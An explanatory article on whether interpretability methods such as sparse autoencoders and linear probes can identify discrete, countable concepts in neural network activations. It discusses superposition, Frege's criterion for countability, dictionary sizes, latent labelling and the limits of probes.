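# Can interpretability methods find discrete, countable concepts in neural network activations?

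## What would make a concept in a network countable?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, often speak of a network's concepts as if they could be listed. They say that a model has one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, another for flattery and another for security holes in code, and that a better method finds thousands more. This assumes that the concepts are separate and that their number is a fact about the network, as the number of chairs in a room is a fact about the room. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on what networks compute and partly on what things must be like to be counted.

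### Features as directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every position in the input, such as a word piece in a text or a patch of an image. The activation is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron, and a large language model has thousands of neurons per layer.

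A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers suppose a network represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as any function that assigns a number to each input, such as whether a text is a question or whether it is about dogs. On this definition, a feature exists whether or not any network represents it, and there are infinitely many, including the number of words in a text whose third letter is a vowel. Asking how many features exist is therefore not useful, but asking how many a particular network represents might be, provided it is clear what it means to represent a feature.

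The usual account is the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is simply the sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here x is the activation, aᵢ is the direction for feature i, and zᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. Only a few of the zᵢ are above zero for any one input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", whose features would include tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. These are six terms in a sum that has room for a huge number of others.

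If the hypothesis were true in its simplest form, counting concepts would in principle only require finding m, the number of terms in the sum.

The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed. Early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that older language systems assigned to single words, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Only under the strong version would the sum of directions include every feature, and the survey collects several counterexamples to it, such as the days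 of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is much harder to refute, but listing only some of the features would not tell us how many there are.

Researchers also disagree about what "linear" means. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes one reading in which each feature occupies a single one-dimensional direction, and another in which the representations of features add together and scale up and down. The meaning of "feature" varies too. Lee and colleagues point to two well-known studies that looked for gender directions. One examined the step from "king" to "queen", while the other examined gender bias in sentences, such as one about a nurse. The formula doesn't determine whether these are one concept or two.

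### Why neurons failed as units

The single neuron was once the obvious candidate for a unit. A layer has a definite number of neurons, so everyone who counts them gets the same answer. Researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, so that counting the neurons would give the number of concepts.

Treating each neuron as one concept didn't work. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A single neuron might react to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, note that a layer often contains both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single concept. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers,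 while in transformer language models the neurons in early layers are often extremely polysemantic.

Conversely, one feature can spread across many neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) calls this a distributed representation, and it can involve anything from a few neurons to the whole layer.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the storage of more features than an activation has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes that if there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per feature. Each feature can still have its own direction, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further direction must point partly towards or away from some of the others.

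An activation with just two numbers can hold three features in superposition if their directions point 120 degrees apart in the plane. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation's values along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A feature cannot be present to a negative degree, so setting the negative values to zero gives the right answer. When two features are present with strength 1, they interfere with each other, and each measures 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present equally, they cancel, and the activation is zero, just as it would be with no features present. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that few features are present at a time.

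Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, a layer needs on the order of k² log m dimensions for simple weighted sums to read off all m features with a small error. Because this requirement grows with the logarithm of m, squaring the number of features only doubles the dimensions needed. They also show that weighted sums cannot do much better, although more complicated ways of reading the activation need only roughly k log(m/k) dimensions. These results don't show how many features any real layer stores, but they mean that the number of neurons barely limits how many concepts a layer could store.

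Researchers can show that a neuron is polysemantic by studying that neuron alone. To show conclusively that a layer is in superposition, they have to identify more features than the layer has neurons. The argument for superposition therefore depends on counting features, which requires a criterion for when two features are distinct. Gurnee and colleagues come close to stating this problem.

### What counting requires

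In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege wrote that a number belongs to a concept, by which he meant a general term that things can fall under. The same sight can be described as a copse or as five trees, and another as four companies or as 500 men. In each case, the speaker has changed the concept while the things described have stayed the same.

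Not every concept is countable, however. Section 54 of the book sets a condition, which Koslicki (1997) quotes in English in *Isolation and Non-Arbitrary Division*: a countable concept "isolates what falls under it in a definite manner", and it permits no arbitrary division of those things into parts. "Letter in the word 'three'" meets this condition because it separates the t from the h and the h from the r, and no piece of a t is another letter. "Red" fails because one can divide a red thing in many different ways into parts that are also red.

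Ordinary grammar makes much the same distinction. We ask how *many* dogs are in the yard and how *much* water is in the bowl. Unlike a dog, water can be divided in half and still be water.

Koslicki finds that the condition needs careful handling, and two of her cautions bear on networks. Overlap need not prevent counting. Conjoined twins who share a liver are two people, and the printed word "first" has five letters even when the f and the i share some ink. What matters is that the concept draws a clear boundary around each thing. So the leaning directions of superposition do not by themselves make features uncountable. Nor does having parts of the same sort. A building can consist of smaller buildings, because only certain cuts yield a building and a random chunk of wall is not one. By the same reasoning a feature for dogs could break up into features for terriers and poodles without harm,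 as long as the breaks fall in definite places. (She also shows that the condition sorts badly if one takes it too strictly. Water is not divisible into water forever, since a hydrogen atom is not water, and yet nobody counts water.)

Frege's condition allows several right answers to what looks like one question. Interpretability researchers have usually wanted a stricter condition. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there are no variant sets), complete (it includes every feature one needs), and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

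An imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes illustrates the difficulty. One list of units has six entries (red, green, blue, circle, square, triangle) and describes each picture with two of them. Another has nine entries, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and describes each picture with one. Both lists cover all the pictures, and both meet Frege's requirement for counting, just as the same trees can be counted as one copse or five trees. Atomicity favours the list of six, since "blue square" divides into blue and square. But finding out how many concepts the network *has* requires evidence about which list the network actually uses, which a definition can't provide.

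### Five tests

A claim that a network contains a certain number of concepts can be wrong in at least five ways, and each suggests a test.

1. Only one division is possible. If two different lists of units account for the same activations equally well under the same assumptions, the activations cannot decide between them. The technical name for passing this test is *identifiability*: the data and the assumptions allow a single solution, apart from harmless changes such as listing the units in another order.
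2. The same units return on retraining. Most methods start from random numbers and improve them step by step. A second run from a different random start should end with the same units. A method can fail here even when a single best solution exists, because training may not reach it.
3. The number does not depend on the researcher's settings. Many methods require somebody to choose the length of the list beforehand. If the count of concepts doubles whenever that setting doubles, it is mostly a record of the choice.
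4. The units are separate. This is Frege's demand for definite boundaries. Some concepts may instead lie along a continuous curve or surface, a *manifold*, where one can ask how far along a point is but not how many points there are.
5. The network uses the units. Leask and colleagues want components that together explain how the network functions. If altering a unit makes no difference to anything the network goes on to do, the unit may be an artefact of the method that found it.

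A method that passes one test may fail another. For example, it could return the same hundred units on every run only because its designer fixed the number at a hundred and left it little freedom. Failing a test also doesn't prove that the units aren't real. Peng and colleagues accept that units vary between random starts and that broad units split when the list gets longer, and they count both as reasons to doubt that atomic features exist. But they then argue that a real set of atoms could produce the same pattern if a short list picks up only the most common atoms.

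### Kinds and instances

The number of concepts a network needs for a photograph of two dogs and a ball depends on whether we count *kinds*, which are general concepts, or *instances*, which are the particular things of those kinds. The photograph has two kinds, dog and ball, but three instances. Counting the letters in the word "three" involves the same ambiguity, since there are five, or four if we count the letter e once. Frege noticed something similar in the word "unit". In his example, "Jupiter has four moons", "unit" can mean the concept *moon of Jupiter*, which stays the same throughout the count, or each of the moons, which must be different from one another.

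The formula for the linear representation hypothesis has one term for each kind of thing, so it can be used to count kinds but not instances. The term for dog has one direction and one coefficient, and a second dog can change only the coefficient. A larger coefficient might reflect two dogs, one big dog, or one dog in better light. It therefore gives an amount of dog, like an amount of water, rather than a number of dogs. An image network computes a separate activation for each patch, so the dog feature may be active at patches all over both animals. These activations show where there is dog in the picture, but not which patches belong to the same dog. Representing which patches belong together is a separate task called *object binding*.

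The main methods differ in whether they identify kinds or instances. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few units at a time, produces a list of kinds. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read one chosen property from activations, checks for a single kind that the researcher has named in advance, so it cannot show how many kinds the list should contain. Object-centric learning tries to separate instances by giving the network a fixed set of vectors, called *slots*, which compete to describe the objects in a scene. When this works on a scene with two dogs and a ball, each dog and the ball get their own slots.

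## How does a sparse autoencoder produce a list of units?

A sparse autoencoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the activation from that list. Each position in the list is a *latent*. After training, the latents are the units that researchers inspect, name and count. Researchers make choices at nearly every step, and some of them affect how long the list is. The list can still look like something discovered in the network, because researchers don't specify concepts such as dogs or bridges during training.

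### From activations to latents

A sparse autoencoder is trained on a very large set of activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They ran it on 40 million passages of text, recorded the activation vectors at 250 tokens (word pieces) in each passage, and trained on about 8 billion of those vectors. In a network with more layers, researchers also have to choose which layer to study. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) took activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, because they expected to find abstract features there.

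The first half of the autoencoder, the *encoder*, computes a value for each latent. Latent i has a vector of weights wᵢ, as long as the activation x, and a single number cᵢ called a bias:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The dot product wᵢ · x measures how far the activation points along wᵢ. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero and leaves positive results unchanged. A latent is active, or *fires*, when zᵢ is above zero.

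The second half, the *decoder*, gives each latent a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed vector and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. This sum differs from the one in the linear representation hypothesis in three ways: it includes b, it only approximates x, and the researcher chose m before training. The m directions together are the *dictionary*.

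Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce a *loss*, averaged over all the activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on latent activity, weighted by λ. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Making every zᵢ tiny and every dᵢ enormous to match would bring the penalty near zero without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each direction dᵢ at one, while Templeton and colleagues penalise the product of zᵢ and the length of dᵢ.

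The sparsity penalty matters because reconstruction alone doesn't determine the latents' directions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers two latents that are active on every input. Rotating their directions within the plane they span and adjusting their values to match leaves the reconstruction equally good, so it gives no reason to treat the original directions as units rather than the rotated ones. But if most inputs need only one of the two latents, most rotations would make both active on those inputs. Sparsity therefore rules out many dictionaries, though whether it leaves only one depends on further assumptions about the data.

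The autoencoder learns a set of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate the activation vectors it is trained on. Neither term of the loss measures what these directions mean or how the network later uses the activation, so researchers have to establish separately whether the directions correspond to concepts.

The penalty also makes the values slightly too small. Suppose an activation is 2 times a single direction of length one, and the latent for that direction has value z. The loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the best value is 1.9 instead of 2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by replacing the penalty with a rule called *TopK*, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. This also lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly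 instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

Other variants change the same step. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares five versions of the method. One is *JumpReLU*, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero. Another, HierarchicalTopK, trains one autoencoder to work at several levels of sparsity. In all five versions, someone still has to choose the size of the dictionary.

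### A worked example with three latents

The three directions at 120 degrees that illustrated superposition can also serve as a tiny dictionary:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Each direction has length one, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. Let the encoder and decoder both use these directions, with no biases.

If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is 2a₂, or (−1, 1.732). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into the code (0, 2, 0). The decoder then returns 2a₂, the original activation.

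Now suppose the first two features are both present with strength 1. The activation is a₁ + a₂, or (0.5, 0.866), and its dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the correct two latents fire, but each at half strength. The decoder returns (0.25, 0.433), which has the correct direction but half the correct length.

The halving comes from interference between features. Zhao calculates the reading along a feature's direction by starting with that feature's strength and adding, for every other feature, its strength multiplied by the dot product of the two directions. For a₁, this gives 1 + (−0.5 × 1) = 0.5. ReLU removes interference only where the interference pushes a reading below zero.

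The error comes from the encoder, because the decoder would have rebuilt the second input perfectly from the code (1, 1, 0). Setting each bias to 0.5 would produce that code, but the first input would then produce (0, 2.5, 0) instead of (0, 2, 0), so no single bias works for both. Real autoencoders have more freedom than this one, because their encoder weights can differ from their decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues found that when several latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder weights pointed further apart, which reduced the interference. In a replication published alongside their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction (1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular).

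Another way to repair the example is to add a fourth latent whose direction is a₁ + a₂ and use TopK with k = 1. The second input then activates only the new latent, with strength 1, and the first input still activates only a₂. Both reconstructions are exact, but the autoencoder now lists four units, although we built the data from three features. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an autoencoder with unlimited latents and k = 1 could cover the whole space with directions and reconstruct everything without revealing any structure. Good reconstruction and sparsity scores therefore don't show that the units are the right ones.

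### Numbers that go in and numbers that come out

The researcher sets the layer, the data, the dictionary size m, and either the sparsity penalty weight λ or, with TopK, the number k of latents active on each input. Training determines the directions, the reconstruction error and the number of latents that ever fire. If a penalty is used, training also determines the average number of latents active on an input.

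Counting the latents that fire might be a way to count a network's features. If a network had a million features and the dictionary had room for four million, perhaps three million latents would never fire. Researchers call such latents *dead*, and the early large dictionaries contained many of them.

| Dictionary | Network | Latents set | Dead | Latents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, main run | one-layer language model | 4,096 | 4% | 3,928 |
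| Templeton and colleagues, small | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, medium | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, large | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues, largest | GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

Latents can die because of how the autoencoder is trained, so the steep rise in the share of dead latents with size across the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries doesn't necessarily mean the method was running out of features to find. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of their latents died when they took no precautions. They then started the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder directions and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% died even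 in their largest dictionary, which they trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how much data is checked. Gao and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues both call a latent dead if it doesn't activate for 10 million tokens, whereas Bricken and colleagues checked 100 million examples. A latent for something that comes up once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead by the first standard but not by the second.

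In their main run, Bricken and colleagues also set aside 292 latents that did fire, but on fewer than one example in a million. Almost none of these had an intelligible meaning, and the group appeared to be a by-product of training rather than a property of the language model. The final count of 3,636 latents therefore depends on a judgement about which latents to include.

A dictionary can also leave out much of what is in the activations. For each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16 million latents and measured how well the model still predicted text. The reconstructions preserved 98.2% of performance on a common measure, which compares the damage with that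 of setting the activations to zero. But setting them to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison, so Gao and colleagues prefer to compare the altered model with models trained using less computing power. By that measure, it was only as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power, so the 16 million latents were still far from a complete list of what GPT-4 uses.

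### How a latent gets its name

Training gives each latent two vectors and a bias, but no name. To name a latent, researchers run the network on a lot of text and look at the passages where the latent fires most strongly. If those passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers label the latent "Golden Gate Bridge".

Bricken and colleagues point out that many neurons with several meanings seem to have just one when you look only at their strongest activations. So they sampled passages from the whole range, from barely active to the maximum. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals of this range, drawn from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. The 14-point scale included how consistent the examples were and whether the effects on the model's predictions made sense. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't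 form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

Nobody can do this by hand for a million latents, so Bricken and colleagues also automated it. They gave the language model Claude 49 text samples, with the latent's activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation. In a fresh session, Claude received only the explanation and 60 new samples and predicted the activations. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Claude did significantly better for latents than for neurons. It also used the explanations to guess which tokens a unit would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

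Templeton and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, as a direct judge. For each of four chosen latents, it rated about a thousand activations on how well the text matched the label. The scale, given in a later edition of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), runs from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the label cleanly identifies. Strong activations matched their labels very well, and weaker ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, also fired weakly for other bridges and tourist attractions.

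These scores are good evidence that the passages that activate a latent have something in common, but they don't show that the latent is a separate unit. Someone could divide a map of a country into squares of any size and accurately describe most of them ("farmland north of the river"), even though the country isn't made of squares.

One latent in the small language model illustrates the gap well, because a simple program can recognise its concept, Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% when it fired strongly. "Arabic script" is clearly a good name for it. But in the random examples that Bricken and colleagues checked, the latent repeatedly failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the". A different Arabic latent fired there instead, and at least two more responded to Arabic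 and related scripts. The label fits all of them to some degree, so it can't tell us whether the model has one unit for Arabic script or four. (Groups like this also tend to grow when the dictionary does.)

A label can also score well while being too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic method gave the explanation "stop" a high score because it mostly rewarded labels for covering the cases where the unit fires and did little to penalise them for including cases where it doesn't. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose units are rarer and more specific. Templeton and colleagues had trouble checking whether a unit fires every time its supposed concept appears, because the unit might stand for something narrower than its label and because it's hard to collect a fair sample of text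 about an abstract concept.

Gerasimov and colleagues add that a latent with a convincing label may not reappear in another training run, and they cite work in which automatic labelling produced plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Zhao calls what a sparse autoencoder produces a "feature proposal", which seems about right.

### Why the units came to look like objects

Even so, people understandably began to talk about latents as things inside the model, because the best examples behaved much as one would expect a stored concept to behave.

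The best-known latent, for the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the largest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained that dictionary only on text, yet the latent also fired on pictures of the bridge. When they gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent each time. When they set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

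Another latent, for errors in code, may be more impressive. It fired on a misspelled variable name ("rihgt") in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on division by zero and other errors unrelated to spelling. Forcing its activation up made the model produce an error message for correct code, while forcing it down made the model give the result that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

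Results like these are much harder to dismiss than a list of similar passages, because the loss did not select for latents with sensible effects on the model's output. But they are of limited use for counting. Templeton and colleagues picked their main examples because they were easy to interpret, and warned that they were not representative. They also suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet had many features for different kinds of code error. If so, this latent shows that the model represents code errors in some form, but not whether "code error" is one item on the list or many.

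The early papers were fairly careful on this point. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of "true features", but allowed that, on some versions of the theory, asking for the correct number of features might make no sense. The announcement of their work, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), claimed more modestly that there are "better units of analysis than individual neurons", and the scores for neurons and latents support that claim.

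Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries, which produce longer lists of units, generally did better on three measures. They tested how well the best single latent could do each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text. They also measured how well simple patterns of words explained when latents fired, and whether removing a latent changed only a few of the model's predictions. These results give researchers a reason to want longer lists, but they don't show that a big enough dictionary would find the real units.

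Some dictionaries from 2025 and 2026 were much smaller because researchers wanted to compare them with one another. Leask and colleagues used eight for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on activations from a single layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. These 96 dictionaries contain nearly 1.6 million latents in total, more than the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, but each dictionary is a separate attempt at the same list.

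## What does a probe show about a concept?

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of units, and researchers then look for concepts to match them. To build a probe, researchers first choose a property, such as "names a basketball player", and collect examples with and without it. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to tell the two groups apart using only the network's activations. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

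### How a linear probe works

For a yes-or-no property, a *linear probe* computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The function σ turns w · x + b into p, a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that the property is present. Since p is above one half exactly when w · x + b is above zero, the probe splits activation space with a flat boundary. If activations had only two numbers, the boundary would be a straight line.

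This is almost the formula that a sparse autoencoder's encoder uses for a single latent, but a probe learns from labels. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, record the activation at one layer, and adjust w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible, without changing the network.

The choice of examples largely determines which concept the probe finds. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* considers a probe for politicians. If all the examples are people's names, the probe can't distinguish a feature for politicians from one for anything political. If the negative examples are random words, it can't distinguish politicians from people in general.

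Nor does a successful probe show that its concept is a separate unit in the network. Suppose a network represents exactly two features, "about dogs" and "about France", each simply present or absent and each with its own perpendicular direction. The four possible activations are then the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the dog texts from the rest, or the France texts from the rest. But another line can pick out texts about both, and others can pick out texts about either, about dogs but not France, or about France but not dogs. So linear probes would read six concepts perfectly from a network with two features. The number of successful probes mostly tells us how many questions the researchers thought to ask. (It also doesn't tell us whether the network uses the information, which researchers can test only by changing the activations.)

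### How much of the accuracy comes from the probe?

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang measured this for parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, using nearly 40,000 English sentences in which every word had one of 45 grammatical tags.

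They then trained the same probes on a *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Because the tags are random, the probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the true tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. For the linear probe on ELMo's first layer, it was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points.

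| Probe | Activations from | True tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer | untrained network | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, second layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

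The probe with a hidden layer, a small neural network, beat the linear probe on ELMo's first layer by 0.1 points on the true tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and its accuracy on the true tags hardly changed. But even the linear probe memorised most of the random tags.

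The untrained network shows why accuracy alone can mislead. It took ELMo's vectors for single words as input, but its weights were random, so it had learned nothing about how words behave in sentences. Yet a linear probe on it was only 0.3 points less accurate than one on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied on recognising individual words, which is often enough to guess the part of speech. Individual words are harder to recognise in ELMo's second layer, so a probe that does equally well there must rely more on something ELMo learned.

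*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't already contain the random tags. Each random tag depends only on the word, so an activation that identifies the word contains all the information the task requires. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on true tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

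Researchers now often design the random labels to test for a specific shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, with an average gain in *AUC* of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences. Its probes for parity, which has two equally common values, were at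 least 99.97% accurate, while their controls stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is reasonable as a conclusion about whether the information is there, but selectivity doesn't help with counting concepts, because a probe for "about dogs or France" could be just as selective as a probe for "about dogs".

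### Counting the neurons a probe needs

If a concept is a real unit, perhaps a probe should be able to read it from very few neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tests this with *sparse probing*, in which the probe can use at most k neurons. It lowers k from 256 to 1 to see when accuracy falls. The tests cover more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

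Three neurons were enough to detect the phrase "social security". Each also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", but their sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. This looks like superposition, with one feature spread over three neurons that also help represent other features.

A k of 3 can also have other causes. The paper reports separate neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender and for playing football. A probe for "living female footballer" would need all three because the concept combines three features, each with its own neuron. A probe for "athlete" might need several neurons because each responds to a different sport. Researchers can recognise the athlete case by checking whether only one of the neurons fires for each person. That check can't distinguish "living female footballer" from "social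 security", because all three neurons fire together in both cases.

In sparse probing, k is the smallest number of neurons a probe needs to recognise a concept in a particular set of examples. This can be lower than the number of neurons that carry the information, because if two neurons respond to the concept in the same way, the best sparse probe needs only one of them.

Even a successful probe on a single neuron (k = 1) doesn't prove that the neuron and the concept match. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But titles made up less than half of the text on which it fired. The rest was section headings, which were too rare in the random negative examples to affect the score much. The neuron's concept may therefore be "heading", which nobody had included among the concepts to test.

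### Counting the directions that must go

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, approach the problem from the other side, by removing a concept until no linear probe can find it. They train a linear classifier and then delete from every activation the part that the classifier reads:

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

After this step, w · x′ is zero for every input, so the classifier gives them all the same answer. A new classifier may still find the concept along another direction, so the method trains one on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats.

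Ravfogel and colleagues repeatedly removed directions that carry gender from GloVe word embeddings. They used the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. Before any removal, a linear classifier told male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. They conclude that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions carry gender.

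The number of rounds is a poor measure of the concept's size, partly because the researchers choose it before they start. They used 300 rounds for activations from BERT, another language model, and 35 for GloVe, where accuracy had already fallen to 54.4% after 10. A single round can also remove several directions, because a classifier with three classes has three lists of weights and can remove up to three directions at once.

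Ravfogel and colleagues took their labels from a single direction, ranking words by how far they point along the difference between "he" and "she". In that sense, gender in this experiment was one-dimensional from the start, and the later rounds removed other directions that happened to correlate with it. Many of these may matter for bias. Removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", left accuracy at 80.7%, compared with 54.4% after ten learned rounds. But we can't infer how many parts a concept has from the number of directions that correlate with it.

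The number of directions can also depend heavily on how they are chosen. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed a single direction, the difference between the two classes' average activations, and blocked linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds had.

Suppose a concept adds 1 to both numbers of a two-number activation, and the first number is much noisier than the second. The best classifier relies almost entirely on the second number. Removing the classifier's direction leaves most of the shift in the first number, so a second direction has to be removed. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead makes the two class averages equal in one step. The same concept therefore gets a count of two directions by the first method and one by the second.

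The procedure removes only the information that linear classifiers can use. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, although another non-linear classifier, a support vector machine, did no better than guessing.

### Do latents make better probes?

If sparse autoencoders found the network's own concepts, their latents should be good inputs for probes. A probe could use a few relevant latents and ignore the rest, which should help most when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players, happy tweets and front-page headlines.

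The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For the latent-based probes, they passed this activation through a sparse autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe.

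With so many methods, a latent-based probe could look best on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated how someone would choose a method in practice. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with latent-based probes added. They picked a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

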